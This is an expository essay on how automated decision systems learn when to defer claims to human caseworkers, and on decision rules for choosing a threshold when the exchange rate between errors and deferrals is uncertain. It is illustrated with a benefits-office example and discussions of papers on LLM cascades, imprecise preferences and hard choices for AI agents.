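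A smaller OpenAI model judged the answers in these tests in place of human users, and it agreed with human annotators on about 92% of a sample. It also judged every answer, whereas many real users rate none.

### Learning from deferred cases

The language-model cascade in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) does the opposite and learns only when it defers. It passes each question to a small model, then to a larger one if the small model's confidence is too low, and finally to a human expert if the system is too uncertain. This uncertainty is about the confidence estimate itself, so a model known to be right 60% of the time may still answer.

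The system receives the expert's answer only after it defers. It adds the answer to a store of past cases and adjusts three thresholds by gradient descent, moving each one slightly in the direction that lowers the estimated cost. A tiny change to a hard cut-off usually has no effect on that cost, which leaves gradient descent without a direction, so Fanconi and van der Schaar replace the cut-off with a smooth curve during training.

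The cost formula needs prices in advance. An error costs 1, a deferral 0.1 and each unit of computing 0.00001. If we ignore computing, the exchange rate is 10. (The formula printed for training also counts every deferral as an incorrect answer. A deferral would then cost 1.1 and never be worthwhile, so this is probably a slip.)

Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total cost than either model alone on two sets of school science questions and one of two sets of medical questions. The single models also updated their thresholds, so the comparison shows the benefit of combining models rather than of updating. Fanconi and van der Schaar warn that small changes in the assigned costs can make the system rely on one model for everything, and that the starting thresholds affect the final ones. A cascade that rarely defers at first has few expert answers to learn from.

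Jarrett and colleagues study an assistant that can accept a junior doctor's diagnosis, replace it with its own, or ask a senior doctor. Only asking reveals the right answer. Standard bandit algorithms don't work here because they explore by trying different diagnoses, which puts patients at risk and teaches the algorithm nothing. A simple alternative is to follow the best current policy but ask the senior doctor about a small random share of cases. Jarrett and colleagues' method, UMPIRE, weighs the immediate cost of asking against how much the answer should improve later decisions.

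Two papers from October 2026 study other gaps. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that always learns the outcome but sees an expert's answer only if it pays for one. The system can also learn to correct the expert, for example by subtracting two degrees from a forecaster who always predicts two degrees too high. Early corrections are poor, which makes the expert look worse than they are. If the system then stops asking, it never learns that the corrected answers would have been useful. The remedy is to allow for the error caused by unfinished learning and give experts the benefit of the doubt while their usefulness is uncertain. The office could make a similar mistake if it judged a new caseworker on the first week's decisions and sent them no more claims.

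*Online Individualized Treatment Selection under Partial Feedback* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers treatment decisions where we see how a patient does with the option chosen but not how they would have done with the other. A treatment counts as an error if the patient does no better than similar untreated patients typically do. The method starts from a randomised trial, adjusts a threshold as outcomes arrive, and assigns some treatments at random to keep learning about both options. Errors from these random assignments count towards the limit on the error rate, which matters because a failed treatment may cause side effects and expense whatever the reason for giving it. The limit is guaranteed only asymptotically, as the number of patients grows, so the error rate may be higher among early patients.

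### Where the limit comes from

All four methods learn a policy from feedback, but each needs somebody to supply the standard that the policy has to meet.

| Method | What the system observes | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Ratings of the answers it gives | An error limit and the weight W |
| Fanconi and van der Schaar | Expert answers to questions it defers | Prices for deferrals and computing |
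| Gu and colleagues | The outcome of the option it chooses | An error limit and a definition of success |
| Montreuil and colleagues | Every outcome, and the expert answers it buys | Fees on the same scale as errors |

More feedback doesn't remove this requirement, because a rejection doesn't measure how much an error matters. Suppose two offices receive the claims in the worked example with identical ratings, and each acts on as many claims as it can while keeping its error rate within a limit. The first office, with a limit of 2%, acts on 600 claims and makes 10 errors. The second, with a limit of 10%, acts on all 1,000 and makes 90. Both loops work as designed, and the ratings can't show which limit is better.

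### Lenient reviewers

The loop controls the error rate that reviewers report, which is lower than the true rate if they let some errors through. Suppose reviewers pass 30% of wrong outputs and never reject right ones. They catch 70% of the errors, so

reported error rate = 0.7 × true error rate

A reported rate of 4% then means a true rate of 0.04/0.7, or 5.7%. To hold the true rate at 4%, the office would have to set the limit at 2.8%.

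Unreported errors can change the threshold. In the worked example, acting on 900 claims produces 50 errors, a selective risk of 5.6%. Lenient reviewers would report only 35 of them, for an apparent risk of 3.9%. An office that wanted the greatest coverage within a 4% limit would therefore act on all 900 claims instead of 800 and make 20 more errors a month, while its records showed that it was meeting the limit.

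Reviewers as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands would report only about 12 of the 90 errors the system makes when it acts on every claim. The reported error rate would be 1.2%, so the loop would not defer any claims.

Lee and colleagues tested mild leniency by randomly turning 20% of the "wrong" verdicts into approvals. With a risk limit of 20%, the true selective risk rose from 18.1% to 19.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 19.9% to 22.3% for Llama. Both figures are below the 25% that the same calculation would allow, partly because the loop is cautious. Real leniency may do more damage, since people probably miss the most plausible errors, and the system may be most confident about those.

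Overly strict reviewers can also raise selective risk, which rose to 22.4% for GPT-5.4 when Lee and colleagues turned 20% of the "right" verdicts into rejections. The tied scores likely explain the rise. About 32% of the answers with the highest score would now appear wrong, which is above the limit, so the loop would move towards always abstaining and leave few answers in the average.

The office can measure reviewers' leniency by planting wrong decisions on invented claims and counting how many they reject. If they reject 35 of 50, they pass an estimated 30%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. A reported error rate of 4% would then mean a true rate between about 4.8% and 7%. The office should repeat the test regularly because reviewers' attention can decline over time.

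### Random audits and exploring on real cases

A random audit sends a small share of the system's decisions to a careful reviewer, regardless of the system's confidence. This gives the office feedback on claims that weren't deferred, without relying on claimants to complain. If the office audits 5% of the 800 claims that the system decides, each audited claim represents 20 decided claims. The reviewer spends about 13 hours a month on the 40 audits and finds 1.5 errors on average. With so few errors, the error rate could double without the office noticing for months. The office can learn faster by auditing more of the claims at 0.90 confidence, which are closest to the threshold and account for 20 of the 30 errors.

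Learning about claims below the threshold can be riskier than auditing, because a system that learns only from ratings has to act on some of those claims. Acting on 5% of the claims at 0.80 and 0.60 would produce ten automated decisions a month, about three of them wrong. The people affected would lose a review that the office believes they should have, mainly for the benefit of later claimants. An audit takes staff time but gives the claimant an extra check, which can prevent an error if it happens before the decision takes effect.

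The office doesn't have to experiment this way, because a caseworker decides every deferred claim. The system can record what it would have decided, and the office can compare the two decisions afterwards. The caseworker shouldn't see the system's decision first, since it might influence theirs. Together with random audits, these comparisons provide feedback at every confidence level without the system acting on any claim below the threshold. When a chatbot replies "I don't know", there is usually nobody to supply the answer, so Lee and colleagues' loop has to answer some doubtful questions to learn.

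If an office does explore by acting, it should count the resulting errors towards its limit, as Gu and colleagues do, and exclude decisions it can't reverse, such as those that could lead to an eviction. It should also tell claimants that chance partly determines who gets a caseworker. Some offices may want to avoid a lottery. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that learning without randomness is possible in the problems that are easiest to learn with full feedback. But Lee and colleagues note that a predictable learner can't keep its regret low against an opponent who adapts to it. If the office audited every twentieth claim, for instance, a fraudulent claimant who worked out the pattern could avoid the audits.

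## Deciding with a range of acceptable exchange rates

A threshold that adapts during use still needs someone to supply an error limit or an exchange rate, R. An official who finds any R from 4 to 20 defensible could supply the whole range instead of a single rate. The corresponding thresholds run from 0.75 to 0.95. When every rate in the range leads to the same decision, the office can act or defer without choosing among them.

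### The contested band

Deferring a claim costs one deferral. Acting on it costs R times the chance of an error.

| Confidence | Claims | Cost of acting at R = 4, in deferrals | Cost of acting at R = 20 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0.04 | 0.2 | Act |
| 0.97 | 200 | 0.12 | 0.6 | Act |
| 0.90 | 200 | 0.4 | 2 | Depends on R |
| 0.80 | 100 | 0.8 | 4 | Depends on R |
| 0.60 | 100 | 1.6 | 8 | Defer |

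The cost of acting rises steadily with R, so a decision that is right at both 4 and 20 is right at every rate in between. The system should therefore act on 600 claims and defer 100 at any acceptable rate. The other 300 are in the contested band, the range of confidence levels where the better choice depends on which acceptable rate is used.

The size of the band depends on the range of acceptable rates. If the official also accepted a rate of 40, the 200 claims at 0.97 would fall in the band too. If the official could rule out rates below 5 and above 10, the band would be empty, even though the exact rate would still be unknown.

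If the office treats claims at the same level alike and acts on the more confident ones first, it has three policies to choose from: A and B from the small-improvement test, and M, which lies between them.

| Policy | System acts on | Errors | Deferrals | Acceptable rates at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 10 | 400 | 10 to 20 |
| M | 800 | 30 | 200 | 5 to 10 |
| B | 900 | 50 | 100 | 4 to 5 |

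### Keeping a default unless every rate favours a change

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), the economist Truman Bewley studies a similar problem, in which investors can't put a definite probability on an event. He gives such an investor a set of probability distributions instead of one. The investor prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people keep the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

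The same rule works with exchange rates in place of probabilities. An office that defers by default defers all 300 contested claims, which is policy A, and an office that lets the system act by default gets policy B. An office already using policy M keeps it, because A is better than M only at rates above 10, and B is better than M only at rates below 5.

The main objection is that the range of rates doesn't determine the default. Bewley accepts that rationality doesn't require inertia, and that choosing an option incomparable with the status quo would be equally rational. The office may have a separate reason for its default, such as a law that entitles claimants to a human decision. Otherwise its threshold depends on its history, and two offices with the same claims and the same range can keep different thresholds indefinitely.

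### Excluding policies that no rate supports

Two other rules exclude bad options and permit the rest. Maximality, which the economist Amartya Sen defended, permits an option unless another is better at every acceptable rate. E-admissibility, a stricter rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if it is the best available at at least one acceptable rate.

*Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi, 1999) shows the difference between maximality and E-admissibility with two gambles on an event of unknown probability. One pays $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. A person can take either gamble or refuse both. E-admissibility rules out refusing because it is never the best option: at any probability, at least one gamble has an expected gain of $5 or more. Maximality permits refusing because neither gamble is better than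 refusing at every probability.

In the benefits office, both rules permit A, M and B. Both exclude acting on all 1,000 claims, which is best only at exchange rates up to 2.5, and acting on only 400 claims, which is best only at rates of 33.3 or more.

The rules can disagree if M is unavailable. Suppose the office can choose A, B or policy X, which acts on the claims at 0.80 but defers those at 0.90. X makes 30 errors and 300 deferrals. It is better than A at rates below 5 and better than B at rates above 10, so neither A nor B is better than X at every rate, and X is maximal. But X isn't the best of the three at any rate, so it isn't E-admissible.

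Levi objects that maximality compares options only in pairs and so misses this. The statistician Peter Walley replies that the two rules agree if people can also randomise between options. A coin toss between A and B averages 30 errors and 250 deferrals, which is better than X at every rate. Levi thinks decision problems seldom offer every such lottery. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues confirm that E-admissible options are always maximal, and show that with some sets of probabilities the two rules differ even when people can randomise.

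The larger difficulty for the office is that both rules leave it with three policies and no way to choose among them.

### Putting errors first, or settling for good enough

Schervish and colleagues explain that Levi's own theory is lexicographic. E-admissibility comes first, and each later consideration, such as security (how badly an option can turn out), applies only to the options that remain.

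The office could apply a simple version of this by choosing the admissible policy with the fewest errors, which is A. Without the first step, an office that put avoiding errors above everything else would defer all 1,000 claims.

According to *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007), Levi regards security as an innocuous way to break ties. Here the tie-break has a large effect, since choosing A over B adds 300 deferrals a month. The rule also always picks the policy for the highest acceptable rate. If somebody persuaded the official that a rate of 40 was also defensible, the office would defer the 200 claims at 0.97 to prevent 6 errors, even if everyone still thought lower rates were just as reasonable.

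Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means choosing an option that is good enough in each respect. If the office accepts at most 40 errors and 250 deferrals, only M passes among the three policies. This result depends heavily on the targets. B would also pass if the office accepted 50 errors, and none of the three would pass if it accepted only 20. Satisficing can also permit needless losses. A policy with 30 errors and 250 deferrals would meet the original targets, although M has the same number of errors and 50 fewer deferrals. The office should therefore compare the policies that pass before it picks one.

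### Minimax regret and the unit of cost

Minimax regret, usually credited to Leonard Savage, selects a single policy. A policy's regret at a given exchange rate is how much more it costs than the best policy at that rate. The office finds each policy's largest regret across the acceptable rates, then chooses the policy for which this is smallest.

Take a claim with a chance of error q, and count costs in deferrals. Acting costs qR and deferring costs 1. The regret from acting is largest at a rate of 20, where it is 20q − 1. The regret from deferring is largest at a rate of 4, where it is 1 − 4q. The two are equal when

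20q − 1 = 1 − 4q

This gives q = 1/12, or a threshold of about 0.917.

When costs are counted in errors, acting costs q and deferring costs 1/R, which is between 0.05 and 0.25. The largest regrets are q − 0.05 for acting and 0.25 − q for deferring. They are equal when q is 0.15, which gives a threshold of 0.85.

The 200 claims at 0.90 are below the first threshold and above the second, so the system defers them if the office uses deferrals as its unit and acts on them if it uses errors. The choice of unit also changes the result when the office compares whole policies for the month.

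| Policy | Largest regret, in deferrals | Largest regret, in errors | Rate at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 35 | 4 |
| M | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 500 | 25 | 20 |

Minimax regret selects A when costs are counted in deferrals and M when they are counted in errors. With a single exchange rate, the unit can't affect the choice, because changing it multiplies every cost by the same number. But minimax regret compares regrets at different rates. A's regret of 140 deferrals at a rate of 4 is equivalent to 35 errors, whereas M's regret of 200 deferrals at a rate of 20 is equivalent to only 10.

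To say which regret is worse, the office has to choose what stays fixed when the rate rises from 4 to 20. Either a deferral is equally bad at both rates and an error becomes five times as bad, or an error is equally bad at both and a deferral becomes a fifth as bad. The official has no more basis for this choice than for choosing a rate, so minimax regret requires the common scale that the range was meant to avoid.

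Minimising the largest total cost is even more sensitive to the unit. Among the three policies, this rule selects A if the office measures cost in deferrals (at most 600) and B if it measures cost in errors (at most 75). Schervish and colleagues discuss the equivalent rule for gains under the name Γ-Maximin.

The office could compare ratios of costs instead. A ratio doesn't depend on the unit, but the decision would then depend on which costs the office includes, even costs that are the same for both options. At worst, acting costs 20q times as much as deferring, and deferring costs 1/(4q) times as much as acting. The two ratios are equal at a threshold of about 0.888, so the system acts on the claims at 0.90. But suppose that registering any claim also costs more than half a deferral. Adding this cost to both options changes the ratios enough that the system should defer the claims at 0.90.

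### Why one threshold is better than separate choices

Picking a permissible option separately for each contested claim can produce a combination that is not best at any single exchange rate. E-admissibility permits acting on a single claim at 0.80, because acting is best at rates below 5, and deferring a single claim at 0.90, because deferring is best at rates above 10.

Suppose the office does each of these 100 times. Acting on 100 claims at 0.80 leads to 20 errors, and deferring 100 claims at 0.90 takes 100 reviews. If the office had instead acted on the claims at 0.90 and deferred those at 0.80, it would have made 10 errors with the same 100 reviews. The separate choices add 10 errors without saving any reviews. No single exchange rate justifies both choices, because acting at 0.80 requires a rate below 5 reviews per error and deferring at 0.90 requires one above 10.

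Tossing a coin for each contested claim has a similar result. On average, the system would act on 100 of the claims at 0.90 and 50 of those at 0.80. Including the uncontested claims, this gives 30 errors and 250 deferrals, while M gives the same number of errors with 200 deferrals. Alternating between A and B from month to month gives the same average as the coin tosses, so the office should also keep its threshold fixed over time. A fixed threshold avoids this waste, and the official doesn't need to know how many deferrals are as bad as one error.

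The argument assumes that the claims differ only in confidence. It fails in the following situations:

- Errors on some claims are worse. If the claims at 0.90 are about rent support and the claims at 0.80 are about heating grants, deferring the rent claims is the better choice if errors on them are more than twice as bad.
- Caseworkers are less reliable on the claims at 0.80. If they get 15% of those wrong and none of the claims at 0.90, 100 reviews prevent only 5 errors at 0.80 but 10 at 0.90.
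- Some reviews take longer. If a claim at 0.80 takes more than twice as long to review as one at 0.90, the same staff time prevents more errors at 0.90.
- The person choosing knows something that the confidence level leaves out, such as the contents of a claimant's letter.

The argument also doesn't select a threshold. It excludes inconsistent combinations of choices, but A, M and B are each consistent.

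### Money pumps

Money-pump arguments describe sequences of permissible choices that end badly. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, they aim to show that people who violate some requirement of rationality can end up paying for what they could have kept for free, even if they knew beforehand which choices they would face. One such requirement is completeness, which an official with a range of acceptable exchange rates violates.

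Suppose the office has policy A+, with 10 errors and 395 deferrals. It may switch to B, since neither is better, and then from B to A for the same reason. It now has the same number of errors but 400 deferrals, five more than it started with.

Incomplete beliefs can also cost people money. Levi's two gambles together pay $10 whatever happens, but someone with no definite probability may refuse each one when it is offered alone. Elga argues against indefinite probabilities in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, and quotes Levi's defence that an exact number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" given the evidence. An official could say the same about an exact exchange rate.

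One reply to the money pump is that the office is permitted to make both switches but isn't required to. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, and that the argument for completeness needs one that is probably false. The example above works only if an office deciding whether to switch away from B ignores that it gave up A+ to get B.

Bewley prevents the pump with inertia. The office keeps A+ because B isn't better at every rate. But inertia can also make an office miss improvements. Suppose it has policy A and could reach A+ only by trying B for a month. If it considers one step at a time, it will refuse B and never reach A+. For choices that people can foresee, Bewley has them compare whole plans and pick one that no other plan beats. The plan that ends in A+ requires a month of B, but every month after that the office has five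 fewer deferrals than under A.

The office can also keep a record of the policies it has given up and refuse any policy that is worse than one of them. After leaving A+ for B, it would refuse A. This rule never makes the office choose an option it considers worse than another available one. Critics object that an office following the rule behaves as if it had a complete ranking with B above A. That may be true, but the official can follow the rule while still believing that neither A nor B is better.

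A fixed threshold works in much the same way. An office that adopts M acts as if its rate were between 5 and 10, and can avoid inconsistent choices without believing that a rate of 4 or 20 would have been wrong. Doody is less optimistic in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, which treats people with incomplete preferences as already vulnerable to money pumps.

### Can a system recognise incomparable options?

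The official knows that A and B are hard to compare, but a system that minimises total cost doesn't represent that difficulty. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't identify choices like this because their designers build them to optimise. Wang calls incomparable options "incommensurable".

Wang considers two ways to optimise for several objectives. One, which the cost-ratio rule uses, combines them into a single score with fixed weights. For example, a self-driving car's planner may combine safety, comfort and progress using weights that engineers set through testing. Given any two options, either one scores higher or they tie, so they can't be incomparable.

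The other method, Pareto optimisation, lists the undominated options but doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. In Wang's example, a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, neither option is best in every respect, but nobody would find the choice hard. In the benefits office, the list contains all five thresholds, including acting on every claim. The official easily rejects that policy but can't rank A and B.

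Wang also considers measures of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over possible actions. An even spread may mean the options are incomparable, but it may also mean that they are equally good or that the model lacks information. Language models can describe a choice as hard, but Wang argues they are predicting what a person would say rather than weighing the options.

Wang's proposed solution builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's model, in which each permissible ranking is like a juror. The agent would contain several reward models that score options with slightly different weights. If all the models rank one option first, the agent prefers it. If all rank two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the agent treats the choice as hard. Slightly improving one option doesn't remove the disagreement, so the agent's responses fit the small-improvement test.

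In the benefits office, two models are enough, one with a rate of 4 and the other with a rate of 20. They give the same results for the 700 uncontested claims and different results for the other 300. They also rank A and B differently, and saving five deferrals doesn't change this. So software can flag incomparable options once someone has supplied a range of rates, and Wang's claim is best understood as applying to systems with a single set of weights.

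The ensemble flags claims on which the weights people have chosen lead to different decisions, but this doesn't show that the options are incomparable. If the designers widened the range to 40, it would flag 500 claims instead of 300. Its output would also be the same if the committee were divided, or if there were one correct rate that nobody knew. Wang distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, which allows for uncertainty about the correct weights, because the ensemble assumes that no single set is correct. The two differ in what people take the weights to represent, so the office can't tell from the flags alone whether more research would settle the rate.

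Wang presents the ensemble as a concept without testing its technical feasibility, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Wang also leaves open whether an agent that finds a choice hard should ask a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. No known technology lets an agent revise its objectives as people do. Wang doubts that this ability would clearly be desirable, because the agent might adopt objectives that conflict with ours, and some trade-offs between values may be for people to make.

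### Settling a hard choice by commitment

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and involve people in them. She thinks the options in a hard choice are comparable but on a par, and that this relation never permits a random pick, such as tossing a coin. When people are uncertain, or the options can't be compared at all, she sees nothing in how the options relate that rules out a random pick. Wang disagrees with her about minor choices, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona.

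Chang proposes that people settle the choice by committing to an option. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses this account to argue for a limit on AI. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces a problem to one number. If two definitions of fairness are on a par, people can't tell from the data which one to use. They have to commit to one before a system can apply it.

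Chang is developing the idea with engineers and philosophers. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified models. In recruitment, for example, a system would flag a hard choice between two candidates and prompt the hiring committee to clarify which values matter most. The committee's answer would affect that decision and the algorithm's later ones. The team is also prototyping an app that helps people find commitments to settle personal choices.

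The effect on later decisions matters for the benefits office. If officials chose afresh on each claim, they could defer at 0.90 in the morning and act at 0.80 in the afternoon, adding errors without saving work. If they commit to a policy, the system can apply it consistently. For instance, officials who commit to protecting claimants might adopt A, which narrows their range of rates to between 10 and 20. They could then use that range for other decisions, such as whether to hire another caseworker.

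A commitment is easiest to defend when people make it about their own lives, as when choosing a career. Here, officials make the commitment, but claimants bear the errors and caseworkers do the reviews. A caseworker could reasonably ask why an official's commitment to claimants should add 300 reviews a month when the official admits B is no worse. Consulting both groups beforehand would help, although they may commit to different policies.

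### Why deferring every hard case is not neutral

Chang, as quoted by Wang, recommends that a machine facing a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input". Wang objects that people often build automated systems to avoid making the decisions themselves, and that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous.

The benefits office has a further problem because deferral is one of the two costs in dispute. Sending all 300 contested claims to caseworkers takes 100 hours a month and gives policy A, which the office would also get by adopting a rate of 20. Deferring all the contested claims therefore favors the view of people who give errors the most weight.

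Having the system ask an official only whether a contested claim needs a full review doesn't solve this. At two minutes each, 300 questions a month would take 10 hours, and the office would have to decide whether the answers were worth that time. That decision also weighs errors against people's time, so the office could ask someone about it too, and so on without end.

The office can stop the regress by asking about the policy once instead of about each claim. Three officials could spend two hours choosing between A, M and B. That takes six hours of staff time, as much as 18 reviews, and the decision could stand for a year. The choice affects at least 100 deferrals every month, so the meeting is worth holding at any exchange rate from 4 to 20, and the officials don't need to agree on a rate first.
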